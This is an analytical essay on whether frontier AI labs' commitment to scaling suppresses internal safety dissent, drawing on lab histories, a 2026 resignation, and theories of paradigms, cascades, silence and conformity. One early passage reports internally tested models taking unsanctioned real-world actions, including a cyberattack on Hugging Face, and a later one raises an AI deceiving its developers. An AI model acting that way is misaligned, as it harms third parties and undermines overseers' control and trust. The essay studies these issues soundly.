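# Whether commitment to a founding technical bet suppresses safety dissent inside AI labs

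## The claim, its parts and the labs' founding bets

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the best-known Western ones. Each began its AI work with a founding bet, a belief about how people would build advanced AI and why that company should help build it. The dominant belief in the field is now that scaling works, meaning that larger neural networks keep getting more capable as they get more data and computing power.

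Commitment to a founding technical bet may suppress safety dissent. Staff might miss a danger, notice it but keep quiet, or speak up without effect, because too much depends on the bet for anyone to question it. Paradigm lock-in is a state in which money, skills, hiring and reputation make a shared technical approach hard to question, whatever its merits.

The question matters because lab staff see risks before anyone else does. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. In 2026, models being tested internally at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Only employees had a chance to object to those tests beforehand.

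Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On leaving, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Two Anthropic team leads then publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making an AI far more capable than people do what they intend). Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned,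 and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These people seem able to voice concern but not to change much by it, which is a different failure from being silenced by a belief in scaling. Marks blamed money and rivals for their lack of influence, not faith in a method. Still, people who stay silent leave no posts to quote, and a team lead can probably speak more safely than most.

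### Scaling, and the two bets that rest on it

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as any one of three things grew: parameters, data or computing power. For parameters the fitted curve was

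$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. For computing power the exponent is about 0.05, so ten times as much cuts the loss by some 11 percent, and halving it would take roughly a million times as much. The returns are small but one can forecast them. The shape of the network, by contrast, hardly mattered: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

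Acting on those curves was still a bet. Several of the researchers later led the training of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the paper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope differs between regimes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and to behave as honest assistants. Labs have relied more on that stage since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so "scaling" now covers more than it did in 2020.

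The technical bet is that scaling works. The strategic bet is that the world will be safer if a careful lab, which the lab making the bet believes itself to be, reaches advanced AI first or at least stays near the front. Neither bet implies the other. A researcher may be sure that scaling works and conclude that nobody should do it, while another may doubt scaling and still want their own lab to get ahead by some other route.

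The technical and strategic bets also give a lab different reasons to dismiss a warning. People committed to the technical bet will tend to discount the objection that large networks are a dead end or impossible to make safe. People committed to the strategic bet will tend to discount the objection that the lab should slow down, because they believe slowing down would give the lead to somebody worse. Under the strategic bet, a warning can become a reason to carry on, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more it seems to matter who builds it.

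### What the founders set out to do

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit and put its hopes in deep learning, in which a network works out its own method from data instead of following hand-written rules. The announcement did not mention scaling, but it already contained the strategic bet that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. In an earlier email, reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, co-founder Sam Altman had written more bluntly that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that it had to be on the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting,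 any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new principles of April 2026 drop that pledge. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects "periods" of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts. The 2015 announcement has also changed. In the press release copied in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

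DeepMind started in 2010 from a different idea. By Google DeepMind's own account, the lab combined machine learning with neuroscience, mathematics and simulation, and became known for deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. It tested its methods on games. One program learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels, and AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019) gives the mission as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself", which does not commit the lab to building larger models. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, came from Google Brain, a separate team that began in 2011 and focused on Google's products. Google later merged the two teams, so the present lab inherits at least two founding bets.

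Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up, comes closest to the pure case of a lab founded on a technical bet. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders recall noticing in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and making this idea precise in 2019 with scaling laws. They base their strategy on the same bet. They argue that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety research needs frontier models and a lab that can afford them. They grant that this might speed up what they fear, that the whole picture may be wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". They also state a condition for giving up: if safety turns out to be close to unsolvable, the company's job is to sound the alarm and perhaps to help channel effort into halting progress. On paper, this leaves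 room for dissent, but Matuschak's critical notes on the document, *Anthropic*, object that it never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate.

According to Meta, Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook AI Research (FAIR) with the computer scientist Yann LeCun in late 2013 to understand intelligence through open research. In a retrospective five years later, Facebook named self-supervised learning as a long-standing priority. In this approach, a machine learns from unlabelled material, for instance by predicting the next frames of a video, and builds a model of how the world works that it can use to reason and plan. The group wanted to scale this up, but it listed reasoning, planning and memory as problems that needed new ideas. It argued that openness would help everyone make faster progress, and did not claim that the world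 would be safer if FAIR came first.

xAI arrived in July 2023 with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported. Musk's safety bet concerned what an AI should want. A maximally curious AI would favour humanity, he argued, because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, told TIME, for *What to Know About Elon Musk's New AI Company, xAI*, that this was "quite naive" and that it was unclear what "maximally curious" would even mean. On the technical side xAI seems to have taken scaling for granted: Musk had reportedly bought about 10,000 graphics processors before the launch.

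Most of these accounts date from years after the events, and founders remember their bets knowing what worked. Even so, only Anthropic describes itself as founded on scaling. The other labs adopted scaling later or took it as given. This makes the claim easier to test, because a lab's founding bet can differ from its current method.

### From a worry to a decision

A concern changes what a lab does only if somebody notices the risk and voices the concern, and people with authority hear it and act on it. Any of these steps can fail.

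At the first link, commitment to the bet can stop a concern from forming. Strictly speaking, this isn't suppression, which means keeping a concern that someone already holds from being voiced, heard or weighed. A lab that judges its progress by the loss curve will look hardest at what the curve measures, and recruits who share the bet bring no other view to compare it with. Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff applies to this link. The sign of this effect is that insiders rate a risk lower than outsiders with the same evidence, even when the insiders answer anonymously.

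Employee silence is withholding a concern from people who could act on it. One cause is retaliation, the punishment of an employee for raising a concern. Another is the chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished censor themselves because they saw others punished or can no longer tell what the rules allow. If either is present, staff should say things anonymously that they will not sign their names to, and some criticisms should surface only after people leave.

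A voiced concern may still not reach anyone who can act on it. A manager may not pass on the memo, the critic's team may lose its computing budget, or the launch date may be set before the safety review begins. The evidence left by this kind of suppression is warnings that received no reply.

The last link is the hardest to judge. Leaders suppress a concern at this stage if they have settled on an answer before the meeting. They do not suppress it if they weigh it honestly and reject it, even if the dissenter later proves right. They also do not suppress it if they accept the concern and knowingly go ahead for fear of a rival, though that decision may be reckless.

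OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, is an example in which every part of the claim holds. The company worried about releasing the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, and withheld them for a time. Altman now calls the worry misplaced and credits it with teaching the company "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps and learning from each. He may well be right, but his account also means that the next person to raise a worry has to argue against a company history in which caution was a mistake.

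The target of an objection matters as much as where the objection stalls. Someone who dissents within the approach accepts a lab's technical method but objects to its pace, safeguards, products or governance. Someone who dissents about the approach objects to the method itself as unsafe, mistaken or too narrow. If more time and better safeguards would answer the complaint, it is probably dissent within the approach. For example, "This model needs another two months of testing" is dissent within the approach, while "Nobody can make a network of this kind safe, at any speed" is dissent about it. Coxon's complaint, as Nolan reports it, is mostly about the race, so it falls mostly within the approach. A lab could employ hundreds of people to produce the first kind of dissent and still ignore the second, so the size of its safety team is weak evidence of its openness to dissent about the approach.

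### Rival explanations

Lock-in has competitors, and each of them could produce the same resignation letter.

Commercial pressure is the obvious other explanation for suppressed dissent. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI finally dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. In September 2026, Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI for one at a valuation above $1 trillion. Valuations this large would discourage any objection that delays a product. Rivalry between labs would add to the pressure. Dan Hendrycks, who became an adviser to xAI, warned before its launch that a new major developer would increase the pressure to race.

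Secrecy can suppress a concern even when nobody intends it to. Anthropic generally does not publish its research on making models more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote when he released the company's loss figures in November 2026 that doing so gave competitors a clearer view of where it stood. The role of personal power is harder to identify. TIME collected three accounts of why Musk left OpenAI in 2018: a conflict of interest with Tesla, a failed bid to lead the company, and clashes over its approach to safety, so his departure could count as a routine governance matter, a power struggle or dissent.

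Under self-selection, nobody is withholding dissent, because people who find the approach indefensible never apply or soon leave, and those who remain sincerely agree. Finally, leaders may have heard the dissenters and judged them wrong. Anthropic's founders recall that in 2019 several abilities, including logical reasoning, looked like possible "walls" for scaling, and that some of these had been overcome by 2023. People who have seen such doubts proved wrong have reason to give the next one less weight, although that record is much more relevant to whether scaling works than to whether it is safe.

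| Explanation | What should be visible if this, and not lock-in, is the cause |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Objections fare worse the more money or delay they cost, whether or not they touch the method |
| Rivalry between labs | Leaders become more receptive when competitors slow down or accept the same limits |
| Secrecy | Concerns travel freely among people with access to the evidence and stop where access stops |
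| Personal power | The outcome depends on who objects and whom it threatens, and changes when the leader does |
| Self-selection | Anonymous and signed opinions match; the doubters are among those who left early or never joined |
| Heard and judged wrong | Leaders answer on the merits and ask the same standard of proof of welcome and unwelcome claims |

If lock-in is the cause, labs should resist objections to their method more than equally expensive objections to something else. For example, a lab should be less receptive to a request to fund a rival architecture than to a request to delay a release by a month, even if both cost the same. Which doubts are hard to voice should also depend on the lab's bet. Doubts about scaling should have been easy to voice at FAIR or the early DeepMind and hard to voice at Anthropic. The pattern should also appear in periods when little money was at stake,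 such as OpenAI's first years. And the people with the most skill and reputation invested in scaling should be the slowest to worry. Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority is evidence against that last prediction, but it is one insider's impression, and a senior researcher can fear extinction and still believe in the strategic bet.

Some effects of the founding bets probably cannot be cleanly separated from those of money and rivalry. OpenAI said it moved away from pure non-profit status because training required computing power that cost more than a non-profit could expect to raise. The technical bet therefore created part of the commercial pressure, and a comparison that holds money constant will understate the bet's effect. Rivalry is likewise part of the strategic bet. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg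 Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Either lock-in or a stock market listing worth a trillion dollars could explain why a company would bargain over the pace of development but not its direction.

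## Theories of how a shared technical commitment could silence doubt

The idea of paradigm lock-in draws on older theories from the history of science, economics, sociology and psychology. These theories were originally about physicists, construction firms and dissatisfied customers, not AI labs, and most of them don't require a shared technical belief. They also differ on whether a doubt is lost before it forms, before anyone says it aloud, or after everyone has heard it.

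### Problems that do not count

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the solved problems and standard techniques from which a scientific community learns its trade. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a paradigm also gives the community a criterion for choosing problems. Researchers take up problems that they can assume have a solution, and reject others as metaphysical, as the business of another discipline, or as "too problematic to be worth the time". This criterion can exclude problems that are very important to society, such as Kuhn's examples of a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, because they may have no solution.

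Making a superhuman AI safe could be a problem of that kind, and Anthropic's founders allowed for the possibility. If Kuhn is right, lab researchers will prefer safety problems that look like puzzles, such as lowering the rate at which a model gives dangerous answers, because they can measure progress and expect somebody to succeed. Even without a manager forbidding it, few will work on whether anyone can make the whole approach safe.

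Kuhn also wrote that scientists usually set aside a result that does not fit their theory for later. If someone tries to make it fit and fails, colleagues blame the person, not the theory. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, and a person who rejects one without offering a replacement looks like "the carpenter who blames his tools". This makes it much harder to dissent about a lab's technical approach. A researcher who thinks nobody can make large neural networks safe, but has no rival method to propose, may be right and still sound like someone making excuses. A colleague who wants two more months of testing does not face this problem, because that request does not reject the approach.

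### Copying the people ahead

People can also have sensible reasons to discard a doubt they already have. In an information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier people and ignores their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens among people who face no pressure to conform. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), uses a simpler version that is easy to apply to an AI lab.

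Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reviewers decide one after another whether to approve it. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Reviewers see the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. They all want to be right, and a reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own test.

Ann, the first reviewer, follows her test result, so Bob can infer it from her decision. If Bob's result agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his decision also reveals his result.

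Suppose Ann and Bob both approved the model, and Carol's test came out "unsafe". She knows of two "safe" results and one "unsafe" result. If the model is safe, the chance of getting those three results is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability that the model is safe is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70 percent, and Carol approves it despite her own test. She would have approved it whatever her test had shown, so Dan, the next reviewer, learns nothing from her decision. That leaves him, and everyone after him, in the same position she was in.

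To see how often this goes wrong, take the reviewers in pairs. Both tests in a pair are right 49 percent of the time and wrong 9 percent of the time. In the other 42 percent they disagree, the evidence stays balanced, and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree starts the cascade, so the chance of a wrong one is

$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.155$

So an unsafe model would get through about 15.5 percent of the time, however many reviewers the lab added. One reviewer alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so copying helps. But 25 reviewers who pooled their test results and went with the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin when their evidence is balanced, which raises the error to almost 25 percent because Bob's approval no longer proves that his test agreed with Ann's.

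The result depends heavily on who goes first. If everybody knows that Ann's test is slightly better than theirs, Bob copies her at once, and the group is then barely more reliable than one person. In an earlier draft of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this effect. They also show that an overconfident colleague can help the group by acting on private evidence when others would defer. It can also help if reviewers give a probability instead of a yes or no, because each answer would then normally reveal something about the test behind it.

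A cascade could begin with recruitment. A candidate with doubts about a lab may reason that hundreds of able people looked into the same doubts and joined anyway, when most of those people reasoned the same way. But one new piece of public evidence can end a cascade, even if it is no stronger than a single reviewer's test. Belief in scaling has survived years of public argument, so a cascade probably doesn't explain it well. A cascade may better explain a single launch decision, where the evidence is private and there is little time.

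### Who joins and who stays

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that the people in an organisation determine how it behaves. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise the cycle he described. Organisations attract and select people who resemble the existing staff, and people who do not fit leave, so the staff become more alike over time. Founders strongly influence this process because they choose the first members.

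Differences in who joins and who leaves can reduce the share of doubters in a lab without any silencing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skills a lab needs, and 3,000 of them doubt that anyone can make its approach safe. If 5 percent of the doubters and 10 percent of the others join, the lab starts with 150 doubters and 700 other staff. Doubters are 30 percent of the qualified people but only about 18 percent of the staff. Each year, 20 percent of the doubters and 10 percent of the other staff leave. After three years with no further hiring, 77 doubters and 510 others remain, and the doubters' share is 13 percent.

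Even if all 77 of those people speak freely, a team of five drawn at random has about a 50 percent chance of containing no doubters. The chance would have been 17 percent if the lab had mirrored the talent pool.

Most of the fall in the share of doubters in this example comes from who joins the lab, not who leaves. If the lab hired at a steady rate for many years, doubters would settle at just under 10 percent of staff. If hiring doubled every year, they would stay above 16 percent, because most staff would have joined too recently for many doubters to have left. In a fast-growing lab, doubters who never applied therefore affect the share more than those who resigned, although resignations are much easier to count.

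An anonymous survey would not expose this selection process. Comparing the lab with the wider field would show a gap in opinion, but the gap could also arise if doubters change their minds once they see the evidence on the job. To separate selection from persuasion, researchers would have to survey the same people when they join and again some years later.

Any visible feature of an employer, including its pay, affects who applies. A lab's published bet on scaling may sort applicants unusually well by technical opinion, because they can read it before applying.

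### Keeping quiet

A doubter may join a lab and stay without losing the doubt. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways people respond when they are dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a country. They can use exit, which is leaving without trying to fix things, or voice, which is speaking up. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a restaurant customer with an overcooked hamburger. Complaining sends a clear message, though the waitress may ignore it, but if the customer just stops coming, the owner has to guess why. Someone who speaks up can do so again or leave later, while someone who has left can no longer use voice. When leaving is easy, people seldom bother to complain, unless loyalty keeps them from going.

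Frontier researchers can presumably find another job quickly, so Hirschman's reasoning suggests that many dissenters will leave and few will speak up. The strategic bet complicates this by creating an unusual kind of loyalty. People who think a lab would be more dangerous without careful staff have a reason to stay, and that reason grows stronger as the lab gets worse. But they may still keep quiet to protect the influence they stayed for.

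Whether exit is a good option also depends on the objection. A researcher who finds one lab too hasty can move to a slower one, but a researcher who objects to scaling itself achieves nothing by moving to another frontier lab, because that lab is scaling too. Hirschman's logic implies that people with nowhere better to go should speak up more, while Kuhn's implies that colleagues are least likely to take these objectors seriously. Both may be right, in which case labs would often hear objections to scaling but seldom act on them.

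Jacob Coxon published his reasons for resigning from Anthropic, which shows that people who leave a lab can make clear why they left. But he can no longer raise new concerns in meetings there.

Hirschman focused on the individual's choice, while Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, treated silence as a product of the whole organisation. In their account, it starts with managers' beliefs, such as that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers tend to centralise decisions and give employees few ways to report bad news. Employees see what happens to people who speak up, discuss it with each other, and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Silence becomes the default, and managers hear few objections, which seems to confirm that all is well.

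In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken report a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also interviewed working business students, 85 percent of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. These measures are rough, and "at some time" could mean only once. But they come from ordinary workplaces, which makes them a useful baseline. If lab staff keep quiet, the simplest explanation is that they, like other employees, are reluctant to speak up to their bosses. Anyone who blames a founding bet needs to show that lab staff are quieter than this, or that they are quiet about the bet in particular.

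The economist Timur Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. A private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. Kuran assumed that people care about the outcome, their reputation, and expressing what they really think.

Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, gives an example on a numerical scale, which could represent how fast a lab should move. A person wants 30 and would find saying so most satisfying, but would be most popular for saying 70. They will say 30 if they care little about reputation, or 70 if they don't expect to affect the outcome and don't much mind being insincere. Most people say something in between. In a company of thousands, one person's statement rarely changes the outcome, so reputation should weigh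 more heavily than in a start-up of ten.

Each person also has a threshold, the level of public opinion at which they would publicly switch sides. If a few people speak honestly, average public opinion moves and reaches other people's thresholds, so an apparent consensus can collapse quickly. In a passage that *Can "Preference Falsification" Be Defeated?* reproduces, Kuran wrote that people gain satisfaction from displaying integrity, which they give up when they falsify their views. He used this to explain why some people oppose a popular policy even when they know that they are powerless and will suffer for it.

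Preference falsification and a cascade look the same from outside, because in both cases Carol approves a model that failed her own test. In a cascade, she sincerely thinks the model is probably safe and would say so in an anonymous survey, whereas if she is falsifying her preference, she would object in the survey. To catch both, a lab would have to ask her what her own test showed. Irving Janis's groupthink, in which the desire for agreement leads a group to make bad decisions, combines elements of both.

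### Hearing the critic and carrying on

Even open discussion may change nothing. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that the social conditions in which a type of organisation first appears leave a lasting mark on it. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* recounts his view that these early forms often persist despite efforts to change them. One of his examples was the building industry, which is still organised by crafts. That form needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts and workers who could change employers. In the text reprinted in *Stratification and Organization* (1986), he explained its survival partly by how well it suits building work and partly by tradition and vested interest.

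The same uncertainty applies to founding bets. A lab may still be scaling because scaling works, or because the people who know how to scale are in charge, and persistence alone doesn't show which. Stinchcombe was also writing about types of organisation, so applying his argument to the beliefs of a single company is a stretch.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) described a kind of persistence that requires no tradition. He modelled technologies that get better as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to have a natural preference for either of two technologies (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*). If a researcher values her favourite method 10 points above its rival, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to the method they chose,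 she picks the rival once it is more than 10 adopters ahead. Eventually one method gets so far ahead that every newcomer picks it, regardless of their natural preference. Early chance events can decide which method wins, and the winner is not necessarily the better one.

Adoption can also make a technology more valuable without improving it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more if connecting lines use it. AI researchers benefit similarly from using a kind of network that others have already written software and designed chips for.

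Nobody in Arthur's model hides an opinion or changes their mind. A lab could be locked in without suppressing dissent. Many of its staff could doubt the bet openly, and its leaders could agree with them but have too much to lose by changing course.

The labs' histories suggest that any such lock-in is industry-wide rather than the result of one company's founding bet. DeepMind and Facebook both started from other ideas and still came to train large language models. This counts against a strong version of Stinchcombe's argument and is roughly what Arthur would predict, but it would also happen if scaling simply works better than the alternatives. Telling these two explanations apart would require someone to invest as much in a rival method, which increasing returns discourage.

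### Telling the theories apart

| Theory | Link in the chain | What would count against it | Would money or hierarchy alone predict the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn: paradigms | Noticing | University researchers with the same training, but no stake in a lab, see dangers that lab staff miss | No, because the shared method determines which problems people take seriously |
| Information cascades | Noticing and voicing | Reviewers reach the same verdicts whether or not they know their colleagues' decisions | A cascade needs neither, nor a technical commitment, only decisions that people can see and evidence that they cannot |
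| Schneider: attraction, selection, attrition | Noticing | Recruits hold the same range of views as the field, and doubters stay as long as others | Yes, though pay would sort people by other traits |
| Hirschman: exit, voice, loyalty | Voicing | People who could easily leave speak up as much as people who could not | Yes |
| Morrison and Milliken: organisational silence | Voicing and hearing | Staff raise as many concerns under controlling managers as under open ones | Yes, hierarchy is the main cause |
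| Kuran: preference falsification | Voicing | Anonymous and signed answers match | Yes, if pay or standing depends on agreeing |
| Stinchcombe: founding conditions | Hearing and acting | Organisations drop their founding form as soon as conditions change | Largely, since vested interest would protect any founding form |
| Arthur: increasing returns | Acting | Labs switch cheaply whenever a better method appears | Largely, since the technology must improve with use but nobody has to believe in it |

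Only Kuhn's theory really depends on a technical commitment. The others would mostly apply to a company without one, such as an insurer. A founding bet can still matter in them because it determines which doubts are risky to voice. Kuran's argument works for any orthodoxy, for example, but in a lab whose most admired people made their names by scaling, the unpopular opinion is likely to be that scaling is a mistake. The case for lock-in therefore depends more on which doubts people withhold than on how much they withhold.

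### Commitment as a way of getting work done

The best counter-argument also comes from Kuhn. Kindi recounts that psychologists at a 1959 conference on scientific talent were stressing divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. Kuhn replied that creativity in science depends equally on convergent thinking, which works within a settled consensus. He called the pull between the two the "essential tension". Difficult problems take years, and people will not spend years on a method they reconsider every month. Kuhn later wrote that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom get significant work done.

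His best example is the motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, theory predicted only half of the observed motion. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and the mathematics had been wrong, so people had been right to ignore the dissenters.

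In *Normal Science*, Schindler disputes the common view that Kuhn described scientists as dogmatic. Schindler argues that scientists commit to a paradigm because of good evidence and set anomalies aside for practical reasons. Scaling also has good evidence behind it, and a lab that had changed course each time progress seemed to stall would have been wrong several times.

But physicists were just as patient about Mercury, whose orbit also failed to match Newton's predictions. That discrepancy disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory. While they were waiting, nobody could tell which anomaly came from a mathematical error and which from a flaw in the theory. Slightly wrong predictions of Mercury's orbit harmed no one, but waiting could do serious harm if the anomaly is a sign that a powerful AI is deceiving its developers.

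Wray (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, points out that Kuhn's argument assumes individuals working within isolated disciplines. In such a science, some people can stay with the consensus while others stray from it, and the community benefits from both. A lone dissenter in 1750 needed paper and time, but frontier AI research needs computing power that only a few companies can afford, and their managers decide who gets it.

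Kuhn's defence of commitment gives researchers a good reason to keep working on large neural networks until somebody has a better idea, and so to be unmoved by much of the dissent about that approach. But it doesn't justify releasing a model early, cutting back on testing or ignoring a failed test, so a lab would need some other reason to dismiss complaints about those decisions.

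## Experiments on conformity, groupthink and dissent in small groups

Someone who approves an AI model that failed their own test may have changed their mind or may be hiding what they think. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found a way to tell the two apart. He seated a student among people who posed as fellow volunteers but worked for him, and asked everybody to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer, and the students went along with them 37 percent of the time. About a quarter of the students never did. When Asch let the student write the answer down privately, errors fell by about two thirds, so most of the conformity was students publicly agreeing with an answer they didn't believe.

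Asch also varied how many people gave the wrong answer. One person had almost no effect, two raised errors to about 14 percent, and three raised them to 32 percent, nearly as much as a larger group. If one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. Errors fell to 9 percent even when the person who broke with the majority picked a line that was further off than the majority's. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth concludes that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. Even if a researcher is wrong to insist that nobody can make large neural networks safe, their dissent may therefore make it easier for a colleague to ask for two more months of testing.

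In two other variations the student lost an ally halfway through. Errors rose almost to the level seen without an ally when the ally joined the majority, but rose less when the ally left the room for a supposed appointment. Similarly, colleagues might stay more candid after a critic resigns than after a critic changes their mind, though leaving for an appointment is not much like resigning in protest.

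*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) found that the effect has lasted, with an error rate of 33 percent among Swiss students. Paying for correct answers reduced the error rate to 25 percent.

### Janis's model

The students in Asch's experiments knew they disagreed with the group, but Irving Janis was more interested in groups that talk themselves into agreement. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts how Janis built his 1972 theory of groupthink from four American decisions that ended badly: neglecting the defence of Pearl Harbor in 1941, crossing into North Korea in 1950, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and escalating the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two decisions he considered sound, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he thought was his best example of groupthink.

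In Janis's model, certain conditions make a group strive for agreement. This striving produces eight symptoms, which lead to defects in how the group decides. Members come to think that their group cannot fail and is morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake others' silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, while self-appointed "mindguards" shield the group from unwelcome information.

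The resulting decision has up to seven defects. The group considers too few options and too few of its own objectives, neglects the risks of the option it prefers, and never reconsiders the options it rejected early. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for what to do if that choice fails.

A checklist of symptoms is a poor way to diagnose groupthink at a frontier lab, because a lab that has made the strategic bet will show something like two of them whether or not it decides well. Such a lab believes it is more careful than its rivals, so it thinks highly of its own morals and poorly of theirs, and both views could be true.

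### How the model fared

Janis chose cases he knew had ended in disaster, and hindsight makes it easy to find overconfidence in the planners of a failed invasion. According to an article in The Psychologist, he relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial. Researchers have since applied the groupthink label to many other failures, including the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, sometimes with little analysis.

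More systematic work on historical cases supported parts of the model. Esser describes a study of 19 international crises, co-written by Janis, which found that American decisions with more procedural defects had worse outcomes. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions with a standard profile of groupthink and confirmed how Janis had classified his original seven. But they found that how close-knit a group was and how stressful its situation was did little to explain which groups sought agreement, while faults in the group's structure and procedures explained much more.

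| Janis's condition | Evidence from historical cases | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Common to good and bad decisions | Weak, absent or opposite effects |
| Insulation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
| A leader who promotes one solution | Among the best predictors | Four studies support it; a fifth is mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Part of a strong combined effect | Three studies support it; a fourth found nothing |
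| Members with similar backgrounds and beliefs | Among the best predictors | Hardly tested |
| Outside stress and lowered self-esteem | Did not predict groupthink | Harmful in combination with cohesion |

The experiments on leadership are the most consistent. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) summarises an early one, which M. L. Flowers published in 1977. Flowers trained the leaders of four-person groups to be either directive or participative. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and all had to propose solutions for a school with money troubles, failing teachers and a possible strike. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and shared fewer of the facts given to individual members. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

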